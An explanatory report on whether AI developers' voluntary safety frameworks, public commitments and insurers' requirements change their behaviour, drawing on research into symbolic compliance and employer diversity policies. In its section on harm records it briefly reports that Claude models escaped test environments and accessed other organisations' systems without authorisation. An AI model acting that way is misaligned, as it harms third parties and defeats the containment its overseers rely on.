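# Do private safety standards change what AI developers do? Evidence on voluntary codes and insurers' requirements

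## Private safety standards for AI and how a change in behaviour would show

A private safety standard is a safety rule set by a company, an industry body or an insurer rather than a state. AI developers work largely under such rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of these practices into law.

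Private safety standards for AI clearly exist, but it is hard to establish whether they change what developers do. A developer with a written safety policy may test its models more thoroughly than it otherwise would, or hold one back. It may also carry on as before, with a document to show to customers, legislators and judges. The published text can be identical in both cases. Few researchers have measured the difference at AI companies, so most of the careful evidence comes from places where private rules are older, mainly American workplaces but also chemical plants, factories, banks and several lines of insurance.

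### Where the standards come from

An AI developer can write its own safety standard, usually a frontier safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards or delays follow. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two columns of measures for each dangerous capability. One lists the company's own plans. For example, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve its present protections, which include classifiers (separate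 models that screen requests and answers). The other column lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it cannot commit to unilaterally.

Companies can also make a public promise together or to a government. Breaking a voluntary commitment like this carries no legal penalty of its own. Seven companies made the first well-known set in 2023, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In September 2026, executives of six firms signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a means of enforcement.

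The remaining source is an insurer's terms. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for customer support and sales, obtained insurance for those agents after certification by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up. According to AIUC's press release, *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the process involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. The release lists no change that ElevenLabs made to pass. AIUC also has money at stake at every step, since it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rate. AIUC's founders answer that AIUC itself would lose money on a badly certified agent.

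### How an insurer can impose a standard

When an insurer pays for a company's accidents, the company has less reason to avoid them. Economists call the resulting carelessness moral hazard. But the insurer also has a reason to want fewer accidents, and it has some leverage over the company. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) groups the ways liability insurers use that leverage into seven activities, from pricing to engagement with public regulators. The activities that matter most for a safety standard happen before any claim arrives.

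An insurer's bluntest tool is to refuse cover. In underwriting, the insurer assesses a risk and then decides whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. How much a refusal hurts depends on whether the applicant can go without insurance. Most American home buyers cannot, because they need a mortgage and lenders require the house to be insured. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues more generally that where insurance is a condition of doing business, insurers who demand minimum safety standards act as gatekeepers to the market.

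An insurer can charge careful companies lower premiums only if it can tell which companies are careful. Otherwise it has to use rough signs of risk, such as company size, sector and how widely the company deploys its product. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even rough pricing discourages risky activity, because a company that does more of it pays more. (Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, but did the research before taking the job.) But, as Trout grants, a premium that ignores precautions gives a company no reason to take them, and safety standards are about precautions.

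An insurer can also write a requirement into the contract and refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder broke it. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking, have converged on requiring multi-factor authentication (more than one proof of identity at login). Such a condition does little if the insurer never learns whether the policyholder meets it, which is why inspections are useful. Questionnaires are cheaper, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that policyholders often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Trout reports that cyber insurers have begun to scan their clients' systems continuously instead.

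An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy. The standard US wording on generative AI that appeared in January 2026 is an example, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) counts exclusions, along with pricing and underwriting standards, among the ways insurance can shape AI development. Unlike the other two, an exclusion asks nothing of the company. The company still bears the loss and keeps whatever reason it already had to be careful, which may not be much if a large enough loss would bankrupt it anyway.

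Insurance makes the world safer only if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls that surplus the "net regulatory effect" and measures it against a baseline without insurance, typically one where companies face liability law alone. Participants in the debate agree that insurers sometimes achieve this effect, but dispute how often and under what conditions.

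### The policy on paper and the practice

An employer might adopt a written anti-harassment policy, appoint a complaints officer and give all staff an hour of training each year. If managers then investigate complaints and discipline offenders regardless of rank, and harassment falls, the result is substantive compliance, a change in the conduct or outcome that the rule is about. If the complaints officer instead talks people out of complaining and the best salesman keeps his job no matter what he does, the result is only symbolic compliance, which means policies, offices or procedures that signal obedience to a rule without changing the conduct in question. The policy, the officer and the training records are the same in both cases. Sociologists call the separation of a formal policy from daily practice decoupling.

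A policy can be symbolic without anyone lying. The personnel director may believe in it but have no power over the sales department. A symbolic policy can still have an effect, since an employee can later cite it against the employer.

A policy can still benefit a company without changing what the company does. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argues that courts come to treat such policies as what the law requires, and something similar could happen in AI law. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a company in Texas gains a defence if it complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Courts in many states can also take industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, even where no AI statute mentions them.

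A company can also close the gap between its policy and its practice by weakening the policy. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. GovAI judged it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. That view is reasonable, but a study that measured only decoupling would count the change as an improvement, even though the gap narrowed because the company promised less.

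### What a study can measure

Studies of private standards differ a great deal in what they count, and many disagreements about whether standards "work" come down to this.

Adoption is the easiest thing to count. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but a company can do this without changing how it develops AI.

Activity is what people do under the policy, such as running tests, investigating complaints and finishing audits. Anthropic reviewed its own first year and found, among other lapses, that it had completed its latest round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic was more candid than most companies, but the change shows why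 compliance is hard to measure from outside. A four-month gap between evaluations would have broken the 2023 policy but met the 2024 one. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so a finding of compliance means little unless readers know which version the researcher used.

A company's decisions, such as dismissing a salesman or postponing a launch, are more direct evidence of a change in behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A frontier safety framework should produce decisions like this, but a company afraid of lawsuits or bad press might have done the same without one.

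The ultimate aim is to prevent harm, but records of harm can mislead. When an employer introduces a complaints procedure that people trust, complaints may well rise in the first year while harassment falls. Records of AI incidents have the same problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. A developer that never looked for such cases would have none to disclose, and would look safer on a simple count.

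### Careful companies adopt first

The hardest problem in judging whether a private standard changes behaviour is that companies choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may already have been more careful. Even a complete and accurate record of harm would not solve this. If ten of twenty equally sized firms adopted a safety standard on the same day and later caused less harm than the other ten, the difference might have existed before they adopted it.

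| Invented firms | Serious accidents in the year before | Serious accidents in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten adopters | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Ten non-adopters | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| Gap between the groups | 6 | 7 | +1 |

In the year after adoption, adopters had 3 accidents and non-adopters had 10, but six of the seven accidents separating them were already there before anyone adopted the standard. Comparing the groups only after adoption would therefore overstate the standard's effect, because it includes this selection effect, a pre-existing difference between adopters and non-adopters. Looking only at adopters, whose accidents fell by half, from 6 to 3, would also overstate it. Accidents fell by two among non-adopters as well, perhaps because better equipment reached the whole industry. Subtracting those two from the adopters' fall of three leaves one accident prevented as the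 estimate of the treatment effect, which is the change the standard causes compared with what would have happened without it.

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that accidents in both groups would have moved in parallel without the standard, which cannot be checked from the table. If accidents tend to fall by a proportion rather than a fixed number, the non-adopters' drop of one sixth implies that the adopters would have gone from 6 to 5 without the standard, and its estimated effect is two fewer accidents instead of one. A more serious problem is that firms may adopt the standard at a time when accidents would have fallen anyway. A new head of safety may sign up to the standard and replace the old machines in the same month, so that the effect of the new machines is attributed to the standard. Or firms may adopt after an unusually bad year, when their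 numbers were likely to improve whatever they did. A researcher who can assign the standard at random avoids these problems, because only chance then determines which firms are in each group.

Selection is a bigger problem with insurance because underwriters try to choose safer firms. Insured firms may therefore look safer than uninsured ones even if insurers never changed anyone's conduct. But firms that know they are dangerous have more reason to want cover, which can make the insured group look less safe. A raw comparison of insured and uninsured firms can thus overstate or understate insurers' effect on safety.

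### Why employment law, and where the comparison breaks

American employment law is the richest source of evidence on this question. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but did not specify what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers devised their own policies, such as grievance procedures, training courses and equal-opportunity offices. Since the 1960s, large employers have also had to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government every year, so researchers can track a firm from before it adopted a policy to long after.

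AI safety standards are similarly vague, and developers largely design their own. Fryc explains that California requires large developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate recognised standards, but leaves much of the content to them. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". However, AI lacks the decades of data.

Employment researchers can also draw on many thousands of firms, whereas only a dozen AI companies have frontier safety frameworks. These include most of the leading developers, so there are hardly any similar companies without a framework to put in the table's second row.

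The other difference is that the harms people fear most from AI are rare and very large. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 12 developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance of ten years without one is about 30%. Even if a standard halved every developer's risk, that chance would rise only to about 55%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the standard worked, so for AI the useful evidence will have to come mostly from activity and decisions. Commercial nuclear power had the same problem. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Later experience showed, as Trout recounts, that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

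It is unclear whether this difference makes studies of workplace claims overstate or understate what insurers might do for AI. Trout argues that insurers can contribute most where accidents are catastrophic and harm people other than the customer, because market pressure does least to keep companies careful there. If so, the studies could understate insurers' potential effect, since workplace claims are frequent and small by comparison. The employment records cannot test this because they contain no catastrophes.

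## Why a private standard might bind a company or only protect it

Edelman's research on American employers is the most developed account of how a company's own policy can satisfy judges without changing what the company does. In this account, nobody has to plan that result. Legislators, personnel managers, lawyers and judges each act fairly reasonably, and the law comes to mean roughly what employers had already decided to do.

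### From a vague law to a judge's approval

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not define the discrimination it banned, and until 1972 the federal agency in charge could negotiate with an employer but could not sue. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) describes the dilemma this created for employers, who needed to keep the public's approval by complying, or at least appearing to, but wanted the law to disrupt their business as little as possible. A complaints procedure meets both needs, because outsiders can see it and it need not affect decisions about hiring or pay.

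Most managers learn about legal risk from personnel specialists and lawyers, not from case law. These advisers have some reason to exaggerate the risk, since a frightened employer needs more of their help. *Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman and two colleagues, 1992) looked for such exaggeration in advice about a then-recent doctrine that let some workers sue, in limited circumstances, when an employer fired them without good cause. It used published cases from six states to estimate the doctrine's threat to employers, and found a "striking disparity" between that estimate and what personnel and law journals were telling them. Published cases leave out settlements, so the true threat was probably somewhat larger than the estimate. But an employer who overestimates a legal threat will adopt protections against it and choose them for their value in court.

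The protection then spreads from firm to firm. Edelman (1990) tracked when 52 organisations introduced formal grievance procedures for non-union workers, meaning a written right to appeal a manager's decision through at least two higher levels. No civil-rights law or guideline required these procedures, but their number grew exponentially between 1964 and 1983. Organisations adopted them faster if they were large, close to the public sector or had a specialised personnel department. The new procedures had fixed steps and time limits, like those unions had negotiated, but were less likely to let a worker bring a lawyer or make a final appeal to an impartial outsider.

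Promotion rules spread in a similar way. The sociologist Frank Dobbin and colleagues reconstructed the histories of 279 organisations and concluded that equal-opportunity law drove the growth of formal promotion systems after 1964. They wrote that managers experimented with these systems "with an eye to judicial sanction". Both studies explain why employers adopted procedures, not whether discrimination fell. Edelman also concedes that it would be very hard to distinguish a search for legitimacy from a search for efficiency or control over workers.

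How a company handles complaints matters as much as whether it has a procedure for them. Suppose a worker complains that a supervisor promotes only men. A complaint handler with a background in personnel work may see two people who do not get along, and move the worker to another team. That ends the quarrel, but nobody has decided whether the supervisor discriminates, and the next woman on the team may have the same problem. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) calls this treatment of legal claims as management problems the managerialization of law. A procedure can therefore be widely used, and even popular, without serving the law's purpose.

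Finally, the procedures reach the courts. In 1999 Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger described grievance procedures as a "rational myth", a belief that sounds sensible and spreads whether or not it is true. Employers believed that having a procedure would shield them from liability. If judges then treat the procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, without asking whether it works, the belief comes true. This is called legal endogeneity, because the courts take the meaning of the law from the companies it is supposed to govern. But courts can also reject the myth and hold the employer liable, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* notes in a summary of the 1999 article. Edelman and others later counted how often judges do each.

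*Working Law* reports that virtually all American companies have antidiscrimination policies, but women and minorities remain scarce in senior jobs and tend to earn less. This would be expected if the policies were mostly symbolic, but it is also consistent with policies that helped a good deal and kept the gap from being wider.

### How well the account fits frontier AI

In 1992, Edelman listed three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous laws, laws that regulate procedures, and weak enforcement. *Let's Talk* (2019), an essay that applies Edelman's *Working Law* to financial regulation, draws a later list from the book: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries, meaning the lawyers, consultants and compliance staff who stand between a law and the people it governs.

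AI law is ambiguous, and developers have argued for keeping it flexible. *Let's Talk* points out that powerful banks can influence a law twice, by lobbying before it passes and by interpreting it afterwards. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes something close to this lobbying in its study of frontier safety frameworks, whose promises rest on tests of what a model can do. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises, but the science of testing as too young to support legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a California bill in 2024 that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which makes the voluntary promises look more credible, while binding rules are delayed.

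The companies' position is consistent, because a test can be good enough to guide one developer's decision and still too unsettled to fix in a statute. Yew and Judge claim that the safety measures also serve to steer regulators towards voluntary standards, not that the measures fail. Their evidence is largely what companies said and asked for, and it is harder to show that legislators would have done more without the frameworks. They also quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". This is weaker evidence that the policy was symbolic than it looks, because a policy with capability thresholds is supposed to take effect when later models cross them.

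The lack of an outcome measure is more serious for AI than it was for employment, because catastrophes are too rare to count. Test results can stand in for outcomes, but developers design many of the tests themselves. Government testing does not fully solve the problem. Yew and Judge cite reporting that Britain's AI Security Institute often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them.

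In one respect, though, AI is easier to check than a workplace. A tester with access to a model can send it the same request a thousand times and count the failures, whereas nobody can put a thousand identical job applicants in front of the same manager. The measure is missing partly because testers lack access, which a legislature or an insurer could require developers to give.

AI has its own intermediaries, including outside evaluators, standards bodies, certifiers and the developers' own policy staff. Some depend on the industry for money. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers for work on evaluating frontier models. Yew and Judge see the same conflict of interest here as in credit ratings, and warn that the arrangement may not produce tests that expose flaws. This is a reason for suspicion, but confirming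 it would require finding tests that evaluators had softened or dropped.

The inflated legal threat is the part of Edelman's account that applies least well to AI. There is hardly any case law on catastrophic AI harm for consultants to exaggerate, and a dozen large developers with their own lawyers do not need a trade journal to learn what their rivals are doing. Fear of future regulation may have the same effect. Courts have had little time to approve companies' compliance structures, the last step in Edelman's account, but legislators can give those structures legal weight without waiting for judges to defer to them. Texas has done this by providing a defence for companies that follow a recognised AI framework.

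### How a policy can acquire force

A company that adopts a policy has to give somebody the job of running it. That person gets a budget, access to information and a professional reputation that suffers if colleagues ignore the policy. If launches need the safety team's approval, the team can do more than advise. It can delay a launch, and executives who want to overrule it have to do so openly, perhaps in writing. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a critique of Edelman, makes a related point about personnel departments. It accepts much of her theory but replies that managerialization "is not always detrimental". A manager who thinks of discrimination as bad management may still stop it.

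Reputation gives a company a reason to keep its word even when no law requires it. Edelman's own theory depends on this, since the employers in the 1990 article responded to public expectations more than to any direct command. But a company's reputation depends on what outsiders can observe. They will complain within days if a developer fails to publish a promised report, though they may never learn that it ran the promised tests carelessly. So reputational pressure should work well on publication and deadlines, and less well on the quality of the work, unless employees or outside testers can report on it.

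Peer pressure is stronger in a small industry, where a developer that drops a test its rivals still run has to explain why. It can also weaken a standard, because a company that keeps a demanding promise alone may lose customers to companies that made no such promise. Anthropic's 2026 decision to stop promising that it would keep risk acceptable regardless of what its competitors did fits that pattern. A shared standard avoids the problem only if each company can see whether the others are following it.

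Safety promises depend less on a company's goodwill when they can be enforced. A business customer can write a developer's safety policy into a contract and sue over a breach. A regulator can treat a false public statement about safety as deception. A legislature can go further and require a company to follow whatever policy it publishes, which would let an official act before anyone had been hurt. But enforcement also gives a company a reason to promise less, or to write "we aim to" instead of "we will".

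A policy that starts as a symbol can gain substance later. Edelman's 1990 article gives an example in its historical background, not in its data on the 52 organisations. During the First World War, the US government gave workers the right to organise but not to strike. Employers quickly set up company-run unions to keep out independent ones, and gave them grievance procedures that covered very little. The procedures still established the idea that a worker could appeal against a manager. After the war, the American Federation of Labor campaigned to keep them, but had little success until 1935, when a federal law gave most private-sector workers the right to choose their own representatives and bargain collectively. Unions could then negotiate over what the procedures covered, and substantive procedures became widespread in unionised firms.

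The symbol took well over a decade to become useful, and it did so because workers gained the legal power to insist on more. Those who think symbolic policies are worth having can point out that the unions had existing procedures to build on. Edelman's supporters can answer that without the 1935 law, those procedures might have stayed as narrow as employers had made them.

### Insurers as substitute regulators

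An insurer, unlike a company's own safety office, loses money when the company has an accident. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) draw on this difference in *Outsourcing Regulation* to argue for letting insurance replace some government regulation of safety. They argue that any regulator needs information to set standards, decide who may operate, check results and assess remedies, and that insurers already gather much of it to set prices and pay claims. Government regulators on average have no such advantage, and a condensed version of the paper for the Cato Institute adds that they are not paid for performance. Where insurers do this work well, the law needs to establish only whether a company is liable for a kind of harm, and the insurer will work out which precautions are worth the money.

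The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think this view is greatly overstated. They accept that insurers take steps against moral hazard, but think these steps restore only some of the care that policyholders stop taking once they are insured. To do better, an insurer would have to overcome weak incentives, poor data and competition for customers.

An example shows when each side is right. Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion liability from 3% to 1%. The expected yearly loss falls from $60 million to $20 million, and this $40 million saving exceeds the precaution's cost, so the precaution is worth taking. For simplicity, assume that premiums equal expected payouts, with nothing added for the insurer's costs or profit, and that the developer cares only about average costs.

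| Developer's position | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Fall in the insurer's expected payout | Does it pay the developer to spend $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, uninsured | $40 million | No insurer | Yes |
| Only $500 million to lose, uninsured | $10 million | No insurer | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects the precaution | $40 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Full cover, premium ignores the precaution | $0 | $40 million | No |
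| Solvent, $50 million policy, premium ignores the precaution | $39 million | $1 million | Yes |

The solvent developer takes the precaution without an insurer because liability law already gives it the right incentive. Full cover destroys that incentive if the price is the same whether or not the developer takes the precaution, and a price that accurately reflects the risk only restores it. Abraham and Schwarcz are therefore right that, when a company can pay for the harm it causes, the best an insurer can usually do is restore the incentive that insurance removed.

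The case for insurance is stronger for the developer with $500 million to lose. Bankruptcy caps its loss, so without insurance a $30 million precaution saves it 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. Any uninsured developer with less than $1.5 billion to lose would skip the precaution. If this developer had full cover at a price that reflected its precautions, being careful would cut its premium by $40 million, so it would spend the $30 million.

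But the developer would not buy the cover voluntarily. With no insurance and no precaution, its expected loss is $15 million a year. Full cover would cost it $20 million in premiums plus $30 million for the precaution. A legislature, an investor or a large customer would have to make insurance a condition of doing business. Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument is therefore strongest for companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause and are required to insure against it.

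If the developer took the precaution, the insurer's expected payout would fall by $40 million, so a discount of between $30 million and $40 million would leave both companies better off than the flat premium. But the insurer has to verify the precaution, and the joint gain is only $10 million a year. If a trustworthy inspection costs more than that, the flat premium stays. The problem is worse for AI because nobody has the accident records that would show whether a given safeguard cuts the risk from 3% to 1% or hardly at all.

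Poor data also explains why competition can be harmful. If every insurer knew the true odds, a lenient one would have to charge $60 million for a policy with no conditions. A strict one could require the precaution and win the customer, because the policy and the precaution together would cost the developer $50 million. Suppose instead that the lenient insurer wrongly believes the chance of a loss is 2% whatever the developer does. It charges $40 million, sets no conditions and wins the customer. Because a major loss may not happen for decades, an insurer that underestimates the risk can keep winning customers for a long time.

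Under the $50 million policy, the precaution cuts the insurer's expected payout only from $1.5 million to $0.5 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year on getting it adopted. The solvent developer takes the precaution anyway because it still bears the other $1.95 billion. A researcher who saw that the company was insured and careful might credit the insurer, even though almost all of the incentive came from the uninsured loss. The developer with $500 million to lose would stay careless even if the insurer passed on its whole saving, since that would raise the benefit of the precaution only from $10 million to $11 million. The limits on actual AI policies are therefore as important as their conditions.

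### Predictions that separate the theories

Standards can spread quickly whether they change companies' conduct or only protect the companies, so the explanations differ mainly in what they predict after adoption. If policies are mainly symbolic, conduct at companies that adopt one should change little compared with similar companies that don't, and judges should give a neglected policy nearly as much credit as a working one. If internal authority matters most, two companies with the same written policy should behave differently depending on whether anyone has the power to stop a manager. If outside enforcement matters most, conduct should improve when inspections begin and worsen when they end. If symbolic policies gain substance over time, their effect should start small and grow over the years, so a two-year study could miss it.

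Whether an AI developer treats its safety framework as binding should show in what it does when the framework would delay a profitable model. A developer that considers itself bound will sometimes accept the delay, while one that uses the framework for protection will tend to reinterpret or rewrite the rule shortly before it would take effect. A single revision is weak evidence, since the company may have learned that the rule was badly designed. But it would be hard to explain a series of revisions as learning if they all loosened the rule just before a launch.

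Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument implies that companies will become more careful where insurers cover a large share of the loss and can see which precautions their customers take. The improvement should be greatest among companies that could not otherwise pay for the harm they cause and are required to buy insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz's view implies that insured companies will rarely be more careful than they would be without insurance, even when insurers have a lot at stake. Small policies cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect an insurer with $1 million to gain to ask for very little.

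## Employers' records over decades and the workplace policies that changed outcomes

If internal authority matters more than the written policy, employers who put somebody in charge of a goal should get better results than employers who only announce it. Researchers can check this with the workforce reports that large American employers file each year. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) uses these reports for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Interviewers also telephoned each workplace's personnel department to ask which of seven diversity policies the workplace had ever had, and in which years. The combined data contain 16,265 yearly workplace records, with a median of 25 years per workplace.

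### Comparing a workplace with itself

In the average workplace in the sample, white women's share of management jobs rose from 16% to 26% over the period, and black women's from 0.4% to 2%. Almost any policy that spread during those decades would therefore look successful at the firms that adopted it, and those firms may already have been friendlier to women.

Kalev and her colleagues used a fixed-effects model, which extends the difference-in-differences calculation to hundreds of workplaces that adopt policies in different years. The model compares the years when a workplace had a committee, for example, with the years when it did not, and subtracts the change common to all workplaces over the same period. Permanent features of a workplace, such as its industry or town, drop out of the comparison because they are the same before and after. The researchers also adjusted for many features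 that do change, including the workplace's size, the local labour force and its other personnel policies. As with any difference-in-differences estimate, an unmeasured change that coincides with the policy can still be mistaken for its effect.

The results are changes in odds, which are easy to misread as changes in share. If 23 of every 100 managers are white women, the odds that a manager is a white woman are 23 to 77, or about 0.30. After workplaces set up a diversity committee, those odds rose by an average of 19%, to about 0.36, which means 26 white women per 100 managers, an increase of three. For a small group, the odds and the share change by nearly the same percentage, but even a large percentage increase adds few people. Black women's odds rose by 27% after a committee was set up, which raised their share from 1.4% to 1.8%, or one more black woman for every 250 managers.

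| Policy | White women's odds | Black women's odds | Black men's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring programme | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking programme | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
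| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

"No clear change" here means that the estimate was too close to zero, given its margin of error, to count as statistically significant.

### Putting someone in charge

Kalev and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether an employer makes a particular person or group responsible for progress. A committee, a full-time diversity manager and an affirmative action plan all do this. (The plan is a yearly document in which an employer reviews its workforce and sets hiring goals, and federal rules require the official in charge to have authority, resources and access to top management.) Training and ratings instead try to change how individual managers think, while networking and mentoring help individual workers. Kalev and colleagues draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that executives with a specialised goal should appoint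 specialists to pursue it. When everyone shares responsibility for diversity but no one has it as their main job, managers with production targets neglect it, and the policy becomes disconnected from daily practice.

*Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2017) describes how a committee can prevent employers from adopting diversity policies without carrying them out. Senior people from different departments meet, typically every month, to review figures on hiring, promotion and pay and find problems. Back in their own departments, they are the first to notice if nobody carries out an agreed change. A diversity manager can have a similar effect by asking awkward questions. One at a Massachusetts electronics company described the job as repeatedly asking "why this person, why not that person?"

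An earlier study by Edelman and Stephen Petterson, as Kalev and colleagues recount, found that equal-opportunity departments increased diversity only indirectly, by expanding special recruitment programmes. The 2006 analysis adjusted for recruitment programmes and still found gains after employers appointed diversity staff, so recruitment does not seem to explain the whole effect.

Kalev and colleagues also concluded that the other four policies work better where somebody is responsible for diversity. The evidence for this is thinner than for the direct effect. They tested 12 combinations of four policies and three disadvantaged groups, and responsibility clearly improved the result in four of them, one for each policy. Training and ratings worked better for white women, mentoring for black women and networking for black men. Chance alone would rarely produce four such results, and none of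 the 12 pointed clearly the other way. But this isn't enough evidence for a safety manager to conclude that a committee would make any training course effective.

Training does sometimes work. In *Getting to Diversity*, Dobbin and Kalev (2022) re-analysed 806 workplaces, mostly the same ones, and divided mandatory diversity training for managers by its content. After courses that concentrated on the law, black women's odds of a management job fell by 13% and white women's by 11%. After courses on cultural inclusion, black men's odds rose by 11%, with no clear change for women of either group. Dobbin and Kalev attribute the declines to managers resenting an attempt to control what they think. The workforce records cannot confirm this because they show who became a manager but not why.

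### Lawsuits, inspections and the expectation of questions

Government enforcement also had effects. In the 2006 study, the odds of a management job rose by 15% for white women, 4% for black women and 3% for black men after an employer's first lawsuit under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans job discrimination. The odds rose by 8% for both white women and black men after a first compliance review, in which federal officials examine a government contractor's personnel practices and results. Becoming a contractor, which makes an employer subject to these reviews, produced no direct gain for any of the three groups.

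Kalev and Dobbin examined enforcement over time in another 2006 article. According to their later summary, lawsuits and reviews had both increased diversity, but reviews became ineffective under the Reagan administration, which enforced the law less vigorously. This fits the prediction that conduct depends on outside enforcement, although it shows only that reviews stopped producing gains, not that employers resumed their earlier practices.

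The size of the enforcement effects depends a good deal on the statistical model. In the 2022 re-analysis, Dobbin and Kalev combined lawsuits with formal complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. White women's odds still rose by 8% after an employer's first suit or complaint, but the gains for black women and black men disappeared. Compliance reviews still had an 8% effect for black men, but no longer had an effect for white women. A complaint is a milder shock than a lawsuit, so some weakening is unsurprising. The safest reading is that enforcement helped some groups by several per cent, but that the exact figure for any one group is unreliable.

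Enforcement can also change how well a company's own policies work. In *Rage against the Iron Cage*, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) studied 816 workplaces over 18,452 establishment-years and added Hispanic and Asian managers to the comparison. They looked at written tests for management candidates, among other policies. Tests should make it harder for managers to hire their friends, but without any monitoring, the management shares of all seven disadvantaged groups fell by 10% to 17% after tests were introduced. Older case studies found that some managers gave the test only to black applicants, or told them they had failed without marking their answers, which may explain the declines. The declines disappeared where the employer had a federal contract, and remained only for black men and black women where it had a diversity manager.

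Dobbin and his co-authors attribute this to managers who check their own decisions because somebody may ask about them later. Their evidence is that being a contractor, and thus open to review, improved the results of company policies, whereas having gone through a review or a lawsuit did not. In the 2006 sample, only 32% of contractors had ever faced a review, so for most of them it was only a possibility. In the same sample, white women's odds of a management job after diversity training rose by 11% at contractors but fell by 9% at other employers.

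Unmonitored grievance procedures for discrimination complaints preceded declines for most groups. Where employers had a diversity manager, black men gained after such a procedure was introduced, but white women, Hispanic women and Asian men still lost ground. Across all the policies and groups, the researchers tested 80 combinations of policy and monitor. Monitoring clearly improved the result in 27 and worsened it in three. Most of the remaining 50 neither support the theory nor count strongly against it.

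### Harassment complaints and harassment training

The 2022 re-analysis also covers policies against harassment, which come closest to the example of the anti-harassment policy that exists only on paper. Dobbin and Kalev looked separately at internal complaint procedures, training for managers and training for all staff. They then extended the workforce records from 2002 to 2015, giving them 26,888 establishment-years.

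| Harassment policy | White women's odds, to 2002 | White women's odds, to 2015 | Black women's odds, to 2002 | Black women's odds, to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint procedure | No clear change | −4% | −4% | No clear change |
| Training for managers | +6% | +5% | +4% | No clear change |
| Training for all staff | −4% | −3% | −3% | No clear change |

Only the training results for white women hold up in both periods, with gains after companies trained managers and losses after they trained everybody. Managers may respond better when the company asks them to help solve a problem than when it treats them as its cause. This would fit what Dobbin and Kalev argue about other programmes, but the analysis does not test it directly.

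Complaint procedures did worse for other groups. The odds for Hispanic and Asian men and women fell by between 3% and 8% in both periods. Dobbin and Kalev suspect retaliation. They note in their 2017 chapter that 45% of the nearly 90,000 discrimination complaints made to the EEOC in 2015 included a charge of retaliation. That makes their suspicion plausible, but the figure covers only people who complained to the government, and workers whose employers handled their complaints well had less reason to do so.

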